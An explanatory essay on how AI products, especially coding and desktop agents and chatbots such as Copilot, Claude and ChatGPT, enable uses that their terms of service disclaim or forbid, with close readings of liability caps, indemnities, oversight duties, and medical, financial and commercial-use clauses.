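# When AI products enable uses that their own terms disclaim or forbid

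## What a product allows and what its terms allow

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) products control how people use them through software, which makes some actions possible and blocks others, and through contracts and policies, which set out which uses are proper and who is responsible for the results. These terms sometimes conflict with what the product does or how the company advertises it. For example, a program may delete files without asking while its contract makes the customer responsible for checking the program's actions, or a company may advertise a chatbot for a purpose that its contract disclaims.

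The difference between what a product allows and what its terms allow mattered less when AI products only produced text, because a person had to act on the text before anything happened to a file or a bank account. Many companies now sell agents, which are AI systems that can also use tools to take actions, such as editing files or sending messages. An agent can do the damage itself, and the customer may learn of it afterwards.

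*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the two layers in software development. It examines the documentation of four coding agents, the controls of the platform where those agents work, and eighteen policy documents from seven providers. Farrag and Saber write that the software controls and the providers' terms "do not refer to each other". The documentation covers particular events, such as an agent submitting a change to a program, while the terms cover "output" in general. Someone investigating a failure may find a record that somebody approved the change but be unable to tell whether anybody checked it as the terms required.

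### What the software makes possible

An affordance is an action that a product makes possible and easy, whatever its maker has written about it. The perceptual psychologist James J. Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book, made up the word to name what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". An affordance depends on who is acting. A flat, rigid surface at knee height is a seat, but that height differs between a child and an adult, and the surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a person. In software, a computer's command line has always afforded the deletion of ten thousand files at once to people who knew the command, and an agent extends that affordance to anyone who can type a sentence.

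Donald Norman brought the word "affordance" into design in 1988, and in *Affordances and Design* he took part of the blame for the confusion that followed. He thought he should have written "perceived affordance", because a designer cares mostly about what the user believes to be possible. Real affordances need not be visible, known or desirable, and some are dangerous. In an agent, a button labelled "Organise my files" is a perceived affordance that the company chose to include. An agent that can run commands can also empty a folder, even if no menu shows that option. Norman held that on a screen the designer controls only what users perceive, but the maker of an agent also decides which commands the agent can run.

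Affordances also come in degrees. Davis and Chouinard (2016), in *Theorizing Affordances*, reject the idea that a thing either affords an action or does not, and instead describe artifacts as requesting, demanding, allowing, encouraging, discouraging or refusing actions. An early version of the scheme, published on the sociology site The Society Pages, grew out of a student's remark that a fence and a rope both mark off a property, but anyone can step over the rope. AI companies sometimes send mixed signals about whether to use a setting. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual page for its coding agent Codex, describes an option that removes both the technical limits on the agent and the requests for approval. OpenAI gave the option a name that begins with "dangerously" and labelled it "not recommended", but also gave it a short alias, "yolo", that is much easier to type.

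A default is the setting that applies when the user chooses nothing, so it strongly encourages the use it enables.

Developers also choose how much an agent does unsupervised. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to work without the user. Its five levels are named for the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper separates autonomy from capability, because a very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Autonomy is also separate from the range of tools an agent has. A program that can only do sums but runs unwatched in the background all day has a lot of autonomy, even though it can do very little. A company therefore cannot attribute a lack of supervision to how capable its model is.

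Users make part of the choice themselves through an autonomy setting, which controls which actions an agent may take without a person's approval. For other actions, the agent shows a permission prompt, a request for approval before it acts. A sandbox is a technical boundary that limits which files, networks or accounts the agent can reach. In Codex, permission prompts and the sandbox are independent, so a user can turn off every prompt and keep the sandbox. The sandbox then protects whatever lies outside it, but not the files in the folder the user has given the agent.

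The defaults for these controls are changing. As of November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, new terminal sessions of the coding agent Claude Code normally start in "auto mode", where a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. The same page warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

### What the documents allow

The written layer consists of several documents. The terms of service are the contract between provider and user, and they often cap what the provider will pay and commit the user to covering the provider's losses. The usage policy lists forbidden uses and uses that need extra safeguards, and providers usually make it part of the contract. In a disclaimer, most often found inside the terms of service, the provider declines responsibility for a use, a result or a quality of the product. Product documentation explains how to operate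 the product, including how to switch the prompts off.

A user who wanted to know the rules would have to gather them from several documents. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of generative AI services, lists separate terms of use, service terms, usage policies and service credit terms for OpenAI. For Google, it lists a general contract, a prohibited-use policy for generative AI and a page of additional terms for particular services. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, read fourteen such documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that the duties in them rarely appear in the products' interfaces, so a developer may see them only when opening an account. Treude interprets the terms as keeping the user responsible for the output, however much of the work the agent did alone.

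A provider's terms can forbid a use or only disclaim responsibility for it. Someone who clones a stranger's voice against the usage policy has broken the contract, and the provider can close the account. A disclaimer about tax advice only states in advance that the provider won't pay for mistakes, so a user who relies on a chatbot's advice for a tax return may not have broken any terms.

A use is endorsed if the provider's written terms and policies accept it, and offered if the product's features, defaults or marketing make it available or invite it. A mismatch occurs when a product offers a use that the provider doesn't endorse, or when a feature removes a check that the terms require.

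### Four kinds of mismatch

A product's features may enable a use that its terms forbid. Suppose an app can clone any voice from a thirty-second recording. Its usage policy forbids imitating people without their consent, but users never have to say whose voice it is. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) discusses a real case in which people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexual images of women and children without consent. The images of children breached xAI's terms on child safety. The paper found no xAI term that specifically covered intimate images of adults made without consent, so the problem in those cases was partly a gap in the terms.

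A company's marketing may promote a use that its terms disclaim. For example, a company might advertise its chatbot as "the tax adviser in your pocket" while its terms state that the chatbot's output is not tax advice and that users should not rely on it.

A setting may remove a check that the terms require. For example, the terms of a bookkeeping agent might oblige the customer to review each payment before it goes out, while the settings menu contains a switch marked "Pay invoices automatically". Farrag and Saber found a similar case at GitHub, the code-hosting company, whose documentation calls the permission prompt a key safety mechanism and then describes an autopilot mode without it.

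A lawyer could reply that this is not a contradiction, because a person can delegate a check and still be responsible for it. Farrag and Saber accept this for Cursor, a code editor whose maker offers automatic approval of low-risk changes. Under an ordinary reading of the contract, a user who leaves the evaluation to the provider's own software remains responsible for it. But Farrag and Saber object that the platform records the same approval whether a person or the software made the judgement, so nobody can tell from the record whether the user did the checking.

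Finally, the terms may be written for a text generator even though the product takes actions. Suppose a travel assistant books a non-refundable flight for the wrong week. Its terms warn that "output may be inaccurate" and tell the customer to check it before relying on it. That is sensible advice for text, but it doesn't help much when the agent has already paid for the ticket. Treude notes, however, that Anthropic's consumer terms cover "Actions" as well as outputs, and that the definition includes manipulating software.

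### When a gap is ordinary

It is normal for a product to allow some uses its maker does not approve of, and rewording the terms will not change that. A word processor can produce a forged contract, but a rule against fraud in its terms does not contradict the product. The rule still gives the company grounds to cut off a customer it catches committing fraud.

*AI safety is not a model property*, an essay on where to put defences against misuse, points out that a persuasive email can serve marketing or phishing (fraud that tricks people into giving up passwords), depending on what the sender does with it. The essay therefore argues for defences further along, such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* makes a similar argument about bioterrorism. It says language models will probably be of some help to bioterrorists,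 as they are to people in most fields, and that this makes bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk. That comparison may be too lenient on AI, but it is hard to dispute that a tool useful for nearly everything will be useful for some bad things.

*Why terms of service should be on your AI governance radar*, by Andrews, reports on a 2024 panel where Renee Shelby, a research scientist at Google, said that neither developers nor the people who write terms can foresee everything. A co-founder of Guardrails.ai on the same panel was more critical, saying that many companies have no picture of the ideal use of their own product. According to the co-founder, this creates a mismatch between the product's "intended use" and its "enforced use", which companies could narrow by building constraints into the design.

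The general-purpose defence covers only uses that the company cannot distinguish from legitimate ones. Software that drafts an email usually cannot determine the email's purpose. But when an agent empties a folder, the company's own program deletes the files, and a check can detect the deletion before the command runs, even if it cannot determine whether the user wants the files gone.

Four questions help to separate an ordinary gap from a contradiction. Is the use on by default? If so, the user never chose it, and the company can hardly blame the user for breaking the rules. Does the company promote the use in advertisements, tutorials or on-screen suggestions? A ready-made template for a fraudulent letter would encourage fraud in a way that a blank page does not. Could somebody who knows how people behave with such products predict the use? (Courts and legislators have their own definitions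 of foreseeable use, which differ between the United States and the European Union.) Could the company prevent the use at little expense, without taking away much that honest users need?

Being able to predict a misuse does little by itself to make a company responsible for it. Some customers of a word processor will predictably write fraudulent letters, but fraud is not the default use, nobody advertises it, and to prevent it the company would have to read every letter and guess which ones were lies. The voice-cloning app is harder to defend because it could at least ask for a recorded statement of consent in the same voice. The problem with the tax chatbot is that the company promoted the use in a slogan it chose itself.

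The answers can also conflict. A company may leave a setting off by default and put it behind a warning, yet know that many of its customers will turn it on.

### The photo-folder case

In a hypothetical case, a consumer pays a monthly subscription for a desktop agent that its maker advertises for everyday chores on a home computer, including tidying folders. Permission prompts are on by default. After approving every prompt for a few weeks, she turns them off in the settings, despite a one-line warning. One evening she gives the agent access to a folder of several thousand family photographs, which she has not backed up, and asks it to tidy up. The agent sorts some files by year, but it treats many others as duplicates and deletes them with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Most of them were not duplicates, and she cannot recover them. The terms of service she accepted when installing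 the program disclaim liability for lost data and require her to review the agent's actions.

Real products come close to this. Anthropic explains that Claude Code has a mode for accepting edits in which it can delete and move files inside the working folder without a prompt. In its standard preset, Codex edits files and runs commands in the working folder without asking. OpenAI does recommend read-only access for folders without version control, a system that keeps earlier states of files so people can restore them. Programmers commonly use version control, but a family photo folder almost never has it. A sandbox around that folder would have protected the rest of her disk but left the photographs exposed.

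She did not violate the usage policy, and no attacker was involved. The maker promoted using the agent for this chore, and could have predicted that some customers would turn the prompts off and then make a vague request about files they had never backed up. Prevention looks easy, since the agent could have moved the files to the recycle bin. The maker's best defense is that the prompts were on when she installed the program and she switched them off. The strength of that defense depends on how much a one-line warning could have told her about an agent that, until then, she had only seen behave well.

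## How the terms place responsibility on the user

If the owner of the lost photographs asked the maker for compensation, the maker would probably point to its terms of service. Contracts for AI agents tend to set out who is responsible for the agent's actions, who must check them, what quality the provider promises, how much it will pay for a loss, and who pays if a third party sues. Features labelled "beta" often carry further exclusions.

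Three contracts from 2025 and 2026 show how terms place responsibility on the user. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, include a section on agents. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) date from October, and ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, found the same version in place a year later. Anysphere's *Terms of Service* govern the code editor Cursor and predate its renaming to Grok Build. Bonifacic (2026) reported the change on 30 November in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

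### Responsibility for the agent's actions

OpenAI's section on "dots and agentic features" makes users responsible for what these features do and share on their behalf, including purchases. Users decide how much access, authority and instruction to give them. OpenAI expects customers to give guidance on what to buy, watch their accounts, and promptly report errors to the bank or payment company. But a bank may well reply that a customer who gave an agent a card authorised whatever it bought.

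Anthropic's clause is shorter and covers more. Users are responsible for "all Actions", and they also guarantee that directing Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to take an action will not break the terms or any applicable law. This promise is awkward because the agent chooses how to carry out the user's instruction. Someone who asks Claude to find out what competitors charge may not know whether it will read their published price lists or copy data from a website that forbids copying.

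Clause 1.4 of Anysphere's terms makes the user responsible for evaluating everything Cursor generates, which Anysphere calls "Suggestions", and for "all risks" of using it. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) traces the wording about risk to an update in June 2025. Clause 1.7 covers a feature that runs suggested code without anyone reviewing it. Anysphere promises to label the feature clearly. A customer who turns it on accepts every risk of what the code does, including data loss and system outages, and must arrange the safeguards, testing and monitoring.

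Clause 1.7 is unusually frank, since it describes the feature and the likely damage in the same paragraph. But it also means a customer accepts losses of any size by switching on a setting.

Under clauses like these, customers cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent made the decision. Treude objects that the terms treat delegating a job like using a tool. Treude would rather divide responsibility by stage, so that the person who starts a task, the one who approves the plan and the one who puts the result into service each answer for their own part.

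### The duty to check

Anthropic tells users not to rely on outputs or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy". Like the travel assistant's warning, this rule suits text better than actions, because a deletion has no accuracy to confirm. To guard against one, the user would have had to examine the agent's plan beforehand or keep a backup, and the clause mentions neither.

OpenAI's clause suits agents better. Users must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes giving clear instructions, setting limits, and reviewing actions and communications. A user can therefore check a payroll run closely and a restaurant booking only briefly. But the standard is vague, and disputes about it will arise only after something has gone wrong, when it is easy to say that the user should have checked more carefully. OpenAI also doesn't specify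 whether the review must come before the action.

The duty to check gives the provider a second defence. A customer who never checked what the agent was doing has not done what the contract required. If she checked but missed the problem, the clause on responsibility for actions still applies.

### What the usage policies add

Usage policies add responsibility for rule-breaking to the user's responsibility for losses. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced changes on "cybersecurity and agentic use", which took effect that September. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy*, in effect since 12 November 2026, makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy follow the policy, including when those agents act through browsers, tools or connected systems. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that Claude had taken on "longer, more independent work"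 over the previous year, and describes most of the changes as clarifications.

Because the policy is part of the contract, an agent can put its user in breach. If a freelance translator asks an agent to attract customers and it posts fake reviews, which the policy forbids, the translator is responsible for the reviews despite never asking for them. Anthropic may close the account without a refund, and the breach also triggers the translator's promise, discussed below, to cover Anthropic's losses.

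Anthropic has also lowered the threshold for acting against users. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, found that the 2025 policy let the company restrict an account if it learned of a violation, while the 2026 policy requires only a suspicion. But the new policy adds a warning to the list of possible responses, so the translator might get one before losing the account.

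For some uses, the policy specifies supervision and other safeguards that the user must put in place. A qualified person must review certain high-risk recommendations, such as those about someone's medical treatment, before anyone acts on them. Where Claude controls dangerous machinery without human approval of each step, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it, and the limits on things like speed and force must not depend on the model. Anthropic sets no comparable requirement for an agent that can delete files, although a stop control or a limit outside the model would be useful there too.

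### Quality, the cap and the indemnity

In many legal systems, a sale carries some unwritten promises, for instance that the product is of ordinary quality and fit for its purpose. A provider that supplies its product "as is" tries to cancel those promises. Anthropic and Anysphere both do this, and Anthropic also disclaims any promise of accuracy, reliability or security. If an agent were bad at tidying folders by any reasonable standard, the customer would have no contractual promise to enforce against the company.

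The next clauses exclude Anthropic's liability for all damages, direct or indirect, even if the company was negligent or could have foreseen the loss. In case a court refuses to apply the full exclusion, the terms also cap Anthropic's total liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid in the six months before the loss or $100, whichever is greater.

A customer who has paid $20 a month for six months could claim up to $120, and one who has paid $200 a month could claim up to $1,200. A customer who joined the $20 plan two months ago has paid only $40, so the cap is $100. The cap covers all of a customer's claims together, so a second loss would not entitle the customer to another $100. It also doesn't depend on the size of the loss, and would be the same if the customer lost the only copy of a doctoral thesis.

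Anysphere uses the same formula, but its wording is a little more generous. It excludes indirect losses, such as lost profits, and lets customers recover direct losses up to the cap. Clause 1.7 would still make a customer who had turned on automatic execution responsible for data loss.

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses, and in consumer terms the customer usually makes it to the company. Anthropic's requires the user to cover claims and legal fees that arise from any use of the service or its actions, whether or not the user did anything wrong. Anysphere's is narrower and applies to misuse or unauthorised use, breaches of the terms or the law, and claims that the user's input violated someone else's rights. Neither contract caps what the user may owe, so a customer whose own claim is worth $100 could face a bill of any size if the agent harms a third party.

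The terms also favor the company on matters of proof. Anthropic's users agree that breaking its usage rules would cause the company irreparable harm, and that it may seek a court order without showing actual damage.

OpenAI does indemnify customers of its API and Enterprise plan against third-party claims that the output infringes intellectual property. The indemnity does not apply if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features. It covers only infringement claims, so it would not help a business whose agent had wiped a database.

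### Beta features and connected apps

A company that releases a feature early can label it a beta and promise even less. For beta services, OpenAI does not warrant that content will be secure or will not be "lost or damaged", and it withdraws any indemnity it might otherwise owe. Anysphere accepts no liability for beta features, which it describes as for evaluation and unsuitable for production use. The label can therefore lower the cap on Anysphere's liability to a Cursor customer from at least $100 to zero.

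Agents often work through other companies' services, which adds more contracts. OpenAI makes users "solely responsible" for the actions they take through apps connected to ChatGPT. It tells them, in capital letters, not to enable an app unless they know and trust it and have read its terms and privacy policy. Someone who connects five apps has ten documents to read in addition to the separate sets of OpenAI terms that *Terms of (Ab)Use* lists. Anthropic likewise accepts no responsibility for losses from third-party integrations. If an agent's booking through a restaurant's website goes wrong, the agent's provider and the restaurant can each refer the customer to the other.

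### What remains of a claim

Suppose the maker of the folder-tidying agent had copied Anthropic's clauses word for word. The customer could argue that the agent deleted the photographs on its own, but she would have accepted responsibility for all its actions. If she said that a competent product would not mistake unique photographs for duplicates, the maker would reply that it supplied the product "as is" and warned that actions might not work as she intended. If she accused the maker of carelessness in letting the agent bypass the recycle bin, the maker would cite the exclusion for negligence. If a court set aside that exclusion, the cap would still limit her recovery to $100 or six months' fees.

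Her position gets worse if some of the photographs belonged to her brother. He never accepted the terms, so they do not limit his claim against the maker. But if he sues, the maker can ask her to pay its legal costs and whatever he wins.

She would also have to sue where the terms require. Anthropic's terms send disputes to San Francisco, and Anysphere's send them to two counties in Texas. The Texas requirement replaced private arbitration in a change that ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) dates to 13 August 2026. Anysphere's customers have one year to bring a federal claim and two years to bring a state claim. They may not join a class action, in which many people with small claims sue together. This matters because hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to sue alone when the cap is $100.

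Under the contract, she would get between nothing and about the price of a few months' subscription. Both companies apply these limits only as far as the law permits, and courts and regulators override some of them.

### How common these clauses are

Treude provides the best evidence that such terms are typical, at least for programming tools. The sample came from a published survey of 90 AI coding systems and from industry lists, and included only tools whose terms were publicly available. Two researchers separately read the resulting fourteen documents as they stood in February 2026 and sorted the clauses into four categories: ownership, responsibility and liability, use of data, and delegation to automated systems. They resolved disagreements about unclear clauses through discussion.

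All nine providers gave users generous rights over the output and made them responsible for its correctness and legality. Their indemnity terms varied more. Replit, a platform for writing and running code, asks users to cover any loss it suffers from their use of the platform. JetBrains, which makes programming software, asks users to cover claims about their inputs and outputs.

The sample is small, and a close reading of contracts cannot show how often providers invoke these clauses or whether judges would uphold them. Treude also describes Cursor as placing responsibility on users mainly through its indemnity. That seems to understate how much responsibility the terms place on users, because the wording about users bearing all risks was already several months old.

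Treude concludes that this division of responsibility makes sense for an assistant under close human supervision but becomes harder to justify as agents carry out longer tasks alone. OpenAI's current section on agents addresses part of the criticism by covering access and authority directly, but it still leaves the user responsible for the result.

### The providers' case

Providers have a reasonable argument for putting much of the risk on users. Users pick the task and decide what the agent can reach. They also know what is at stake, whereas the company cannot tell whether a folder called "misc" contains old receipts or someone's only family photos. Users can back up their files with little effort or expense. If the company paid for every loss, some would stop making backups, and careful users would pay higher prices to cover the losses of careless ones.

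Hosting companies face a related problem when customers connect third-party agents, because a host has little control over an agent that a customer has chosen and let in. Vercel's *Updates to legal terms* explains that the company spelled out "shared responsibility" on its platform for building and hosting websites partly because developers now regularly give AI tools direct access to their infrastructure.

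The limits on liability may also affect price. Anthropic and Anysphere both state that they would not offer their services on these terms without the limits. Their almost identical wording looks like standard legal drafting, so it is weak evidence that either company worked out what a higher cap would cost. The companies could still be right, depending on how often customers suffer losses. For example, a hypothetical provider might have a million customers who each pay $240 a year. If one customer in ten thousand suffers a $50,000 loss each year, full compensation costs $5 million, or $5 per customer. If the rate is one in a hundred, it costs $500 million, more than twice the provider's revenue.

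Whether a cheap service can afford to insure its users therefore depends largely on how often its agents cause serious losses. The provider can measure that rate much better than any customer can, and can lower it by changing the product. The customer with the photographs knew what they were worth to her, but she had no way to find out how often the agent mistook unique pictures for duplicates or to reprogram it to use the recycle bin.

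The argument that users are responsible because of what they know is strongest when the user made the mistake, such as giving the agent the wrong folder, and much weaker when the agent carried out a sensible instruction badly. Someone who hires a removal company also chooses the job and hands over the keys, but would normally expect the company to pay something if its workers dropped a piano. The consumer terms of Anthropic and Anysphere apply the same liability cap whether the user or the agent made the mistake.

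OpenAI's indemnity for business customers shows that a provider can accept a defined risk on the condition that the customer uses safeguards. Copyright claims may be easier to insure than lost files, because a court or settlement sets the amount owed, while the contents of a deleted folder are hard to verify. That difficulty is a good reason to limit what a provider pays for lost data, but it hardly explains why the limit should be $100.

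## Products sold for uses that their terms disclaim or forbid

The clauses on responsibility apply to whatever the customer uses the product for. Providers also write clauses that describe a product's purpose or rule out particular uses, and these can appear to contradict the company's own features and advertising. The contradiction is real only if the clause and the sales claim cover the same product and the same kind of customer, which is hard to check because companies sell several products under one name.

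### Copilot "for entertainment purposes only"

Microsoft calls many of its AI assistants Copilot, and two of them matter here. Consumer Copilot is a chatbot that anyone with a personal account can use for free, up to a limit. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that companies buy for their staff to use in Word, Excel and other office programs.

Microsoft (2025) told users in its consumer terms, effective 24 October 2025, that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and that they should not rely on it for important advice. It also restricted Copilot to users' "own personal use". These terms did not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot unless a particular app stated otherwise.

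Although the terms describe Copilot as a product for entertainment, other provisions cover practical uses. Users must check Copilot's information "before you make decisions or act". In the same revision, Microsoft added rules for shopping through Copilot and for "Actions", automated tasks that Copilot carries out on request and for which the user is "solely responsible".

Social media users noticed the sentence in early April 2026 and compared it to the small print of psychics and ghost hunters. The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot ‘entertainment only’ while charging $30 a month for it* (2026) contrasted it with Microsoft's years of promoting Copilot as an "AI companion" for office workers and promising to "transform the way you work". The article also cites surveys in which 44.2% of people who had stopped using Copilot said their main reason was that they distrusted its answers.

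The headline comparison was unfair, however. The price of $30 per employee is for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the entertainment clause does not cover, as The Next Web acknowledges in the article. Office Watch made the same correction but blamed Microsoft for the confusion. That seems right, because a private user who had seen the advertising had no obvious reason to think that its promises were about a different Copilot.

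Microsoft told PCMag that the phrase was "legacy language" from Copilot's launch as a search companion in Bing. Microsoft promised to change it in the next update, according to ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'*. Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer* told readers they had no reason to worry.

Microsoft's explanation that the sentence is a leftover is only partly convincing. An earlier version does appear in the company's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, where the services are "for entertainment purposes" and users should not seek "advice of any kind" from them. But by October 2025 Microsoft had added the word "only" and narrowed the warning to important advice, in a revision it described as making the terms "clearer and simpler". It had therefore edited the sentence less than six months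 before calling it a leftover. Perhaps a lawyer edited the protective wording without asking whether it still described the product.

Other AI companies protect themselves with warnings that users can follow while still using the products for work. ITPro notes that xAI and OpenAI ask users not to treat output as their only source of facts or as professional advice, and that Anthropic warns of errors in outputs and actions.

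### Copilot's terms after the apps merged

The contradiction began to matter more in practice in August 2026, when Microsoft started merging its consumer and business apps. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps* that the Microsoft 365 app would become the "Microsoft Copilot" app, with a colour-coded cue to show people which account they were using. Microsoft keeps work and personal data separate, but a user can switch accounts inside the app, and doing so changes which contract applies.

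Product names have also become a less reliable guide to the contract. Hale (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Microsoft will now sell business Copilot without you needing a Microsoft 365 subscription*, that businesses can now buy Copilot on its own.

Microsoft promises people who sign in to the updated app with a personal account help in moving "from idea to finished work", including polished spreadsheets and, through a feature called Cowork, longer tasks with several steps. On the same support page, Microsoft says that the Copilot Terms of Use and the Microsoft Services Agreement govern what these users do. Critics in April had to combine a business product's price with a consumer product's terms, but the promise of finished work and the consumer contract now apply to the same person.

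Microsoft revised the Services Agreement, effective 30 September. In its summary of the changes, Microsoft (2026) reports that it renamed the Copilot section and clarified which versions of Copilot the agreement covers. The entertainment sentence was in the separate Copilot Terms of Use, so the summary does not show whether Microsoft has kept its promise to change that sentence.

The September agreement, which ConductAtlas archived, contains a more sensible rule. Users may not have the AI services make decisions or take actions "without appropriate human oversight" if the result could seriously affect somebody's legal position, finances or job prospects. The rule allows for serious uses of AI but sets a condition on them. A landlord could ask Copilot to compare two applications for a flat, provided that a person properly reviewed the comparison before choosing a tenant. Under the entertainment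 clause, the landlord should not rely on Copilot for this at all. The oversight rule is vague about what counts as appropriate, but it at least gives the landlord a step to follow.

Work accounts have separate commercial terms. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) records that on 15 November the company clarified the rules on responsible AI use in those terms.

### Medicine

OpenAI states in a general clause of its service terms that it does not intend its products for diagnosing or treating illness. The same terms include a section on ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for medical organisations. Under that section, clinicians must verify the product's information and make decisions about a patient "without relying primarily or solely on the output". They may not use the product to analyse medical images, heart traces or genomic sequences.

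A hospital can use such a product for discharge letters, appointment notes or research summaries without any conflict between the terms. But the instruction not to rely "primarily" on the output makes sense only if the output has some influence on decisions about patients, many of which concern diagnosis or treatment. Suppose a doctor asks which antibiotics suit a patient with kidney disease, checks the answer against a reference book and prescribes one. The doctor has followed the healthcare section, but according to the general clause, OpenAI did not intend the product for this use.

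American law probably explains the wording. The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, which can include software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians. Among other conditions, exempt software must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment, and it must let clinicians review the basis of its recommendations so that they need not rely primarily on them. OpenAI's healthcare section follows these conditions closely. Its restrictions still help clinicians by identifying tasks to avoid, but a hospital can learn more from the general clause about OpenAI's legal position than about how its doctors should work.

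The conflict is sharper for patients, who lack the professional judgement to check the answers they get. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and ask questions about them, with a notice that it is not for diagnosis or treatment. Using it to prepare for an appointment fits the notice. But OpenAI could easily have predicted that people would also upload blood results and ask what is wrong, which is asking for a diagnosis in the ordinary sense of the word.

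Microsoft has used milder wording. TechRadar reported that an earlier Services Agreement described AI services as no substitute for professional advice, and that Microsoft's health bots were not meant for diagnosing or treating disease. The first statement allows a patient to ask Copilot about a symptom and then see a doctor. The second raises the same difficulty as OpenAI's clause.

### Finance

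OpenAI says that its financial plugins and ChatGPT for Financial Services are for "informational purposes only" and that it does not provide financial or investment advice through them. It tells users to apply their own professional judgement before relying on the output, and says they remain responsible for their decisions.

This is a weak mismatch. Financial newspapers and data services also supply information and leave the decision to the customer, and an analyst who uses ChatGPT to compare two companies' accounts is using the product as intended and within the clause. The label fits OpenAI's credit-score services less well, because they include "personalized insights". If an insight were that a particular customer should pay off one of her debts first, most people would call it advice.

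Anthropic's general consumer terms go further and forbid the use. Customers may not rely on Claude to buy or sell securities, or to give or receive advice about securities, derivatives or "other financial products or services". A mortgage is a financial product, so on a literal reading, someone who asks Claude whether to fix her mortgage rate and follows the answer has broken the terms.

Anthropic also advertises Claude for financial services. The menu on the web page with its UK consumer terms lists finance among the industries it serves. The ban is in the consumer terms, while separate Commercial Terms govern API access (which lets other software use Claude) and the business products that refer to those terms. Advertising Claude to a bank therefore need not contradict the ban.

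However, the division depends on the customer's plan, not their expertise. Anthropic keeps Claude Pro, a paid subscription, outside the Commercial Terms even when an "entity" uses it, so a qualified financial adviser who subscribes to Pro is under the same ban as a first-time investor.

Anthropic justifies the ban by saying that it is not a broker-dealer or a registered investment adviser. That is true whoever the customer is, so it can't explain why a bank should have more freedom than a private saver. A better argument would be that a bank employs people to check the work. Anthropic could also make the consumer rule better known. Claude could mention the ban when a customer asks which shares to buy, since the purpose of that question is clear.

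### Work on a consumer plan

Under Anthropic's terms for consumers resident in the United Kingdom, effective from 8 October 2025, Claude Pro subscribers agree not to use the services "for any commercial or business purposes". The matching section of the general terms, which took effect on the same date, has no such sentence, though those terms do limit trial use to non-commercial purposes. The general terms also require customers to cover claims about products they develop with Claude and about misconduct by their own employees, so the drafters expected some customers to be running businesses.

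The UK rule fits badly with Anthropic's definition of a consumer as someone acting "wholly or mainly" outside a trade or profession. A plumber who uses Claude mostly for recipes and holiday plans, and occasionally to word a quotation for a customer, is a consumer under that definition, but using Claude for the quotation still breaks the rule.

A freelance illustrator who subscribes to Claude Pro mainly for her work is not a consumer as the UK terms define the word, so those terms do not apply to her. Anthropic also states that its Commercial Terms do not cover Claude Pro. She could reasonably conclude that neither document covers her, although Anthropic would presumably still accept her subscription.

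The same sentence of the UK terms excludes liability for lost profits and interrupted business, which is probably its main purpose. If customers have agreed not to use the service for work, the provider has a reason to refuse compensation when their work goes wrong. That aim is understandable, because a small subscription fee can hardly cover a whole business's losses. But Anthropic could exclude business losses without forbidding business use. The menu on the page that shows the terms lists coding agents and customer support tools, and a sole trader who reads it would hardly guess that the terms forbid using a Pro subscription for work.

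OpenAI has a similar rule for speech. ChatGPT's spoken output in voice conversations is for "non-commercial use only", and the document containing this rule also governs the paid Business and Enterprise plans. Users also may not distribute the speech or repackage it as a recording, which suggests that OpenAI mainly wants to stop people from selling audiobooks or advertisements made with ChatGPT's voice. A ban on selling recordings would have been enough for that purpose. Taken literally, the broader rule also forbids a sales manager from rehearsing a pitch aloud on the company's account.

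### Building a competing product

Companies sell coding agents as able to build whatever software the customer describes. But Anthropic's consumer terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop products or services that compete with Anthropic's own, and the ban includes developing or training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models".

The clause's scope is unclear. Suppose a student uses Claude to write a program that learns to recognise birdsong. The student is in breach if the clause counts every machine-learning model as a competing product, but not if it covers only models that compete with Claude, since a birdsong detector does not. The second reading is more sensible, but the word "any" supports the first.

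Even under the narrower reading, Claude's competitors are hard to identify because it does so many things, including writing, translating, programming and answering customers' questions. A small company that builds a support chatbot for dentists sells something a dentist could also get from Claude, though the company may think of its rivals as other firms that supply dentists.

Anthropic has a real interest in preventing distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the answers of an expensive one and so can copy some of its abilities without paying for the research. A rule against training on Claude's output would deal with that. But the existing rule also covers ordinary code for a rival product, even if nobody trains a model on Claude's answers.

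Bans on building competitors are common in software contracts, and this mismatch is less serious than the medical one because the risk to the customer is commercial. A founder might spend months on a product before learning that Anthropic considers it a competitor. Under the UK terms, a subscriber whose account Anthropic closes for a material violation gets no refund. A coding agent reads the project it is working on, so it could often recognise code for training a language model and point out the ban at the start.

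### Grok and sexualised images

Microsoft could remove the contradiction between Copilot's marketing and its terms by rewriting a sentence. A policy change would not have been enough to stop people from using xAI's chatbot Grok to undress strangers in photographs, because its image-editing feature made the abuse easy.

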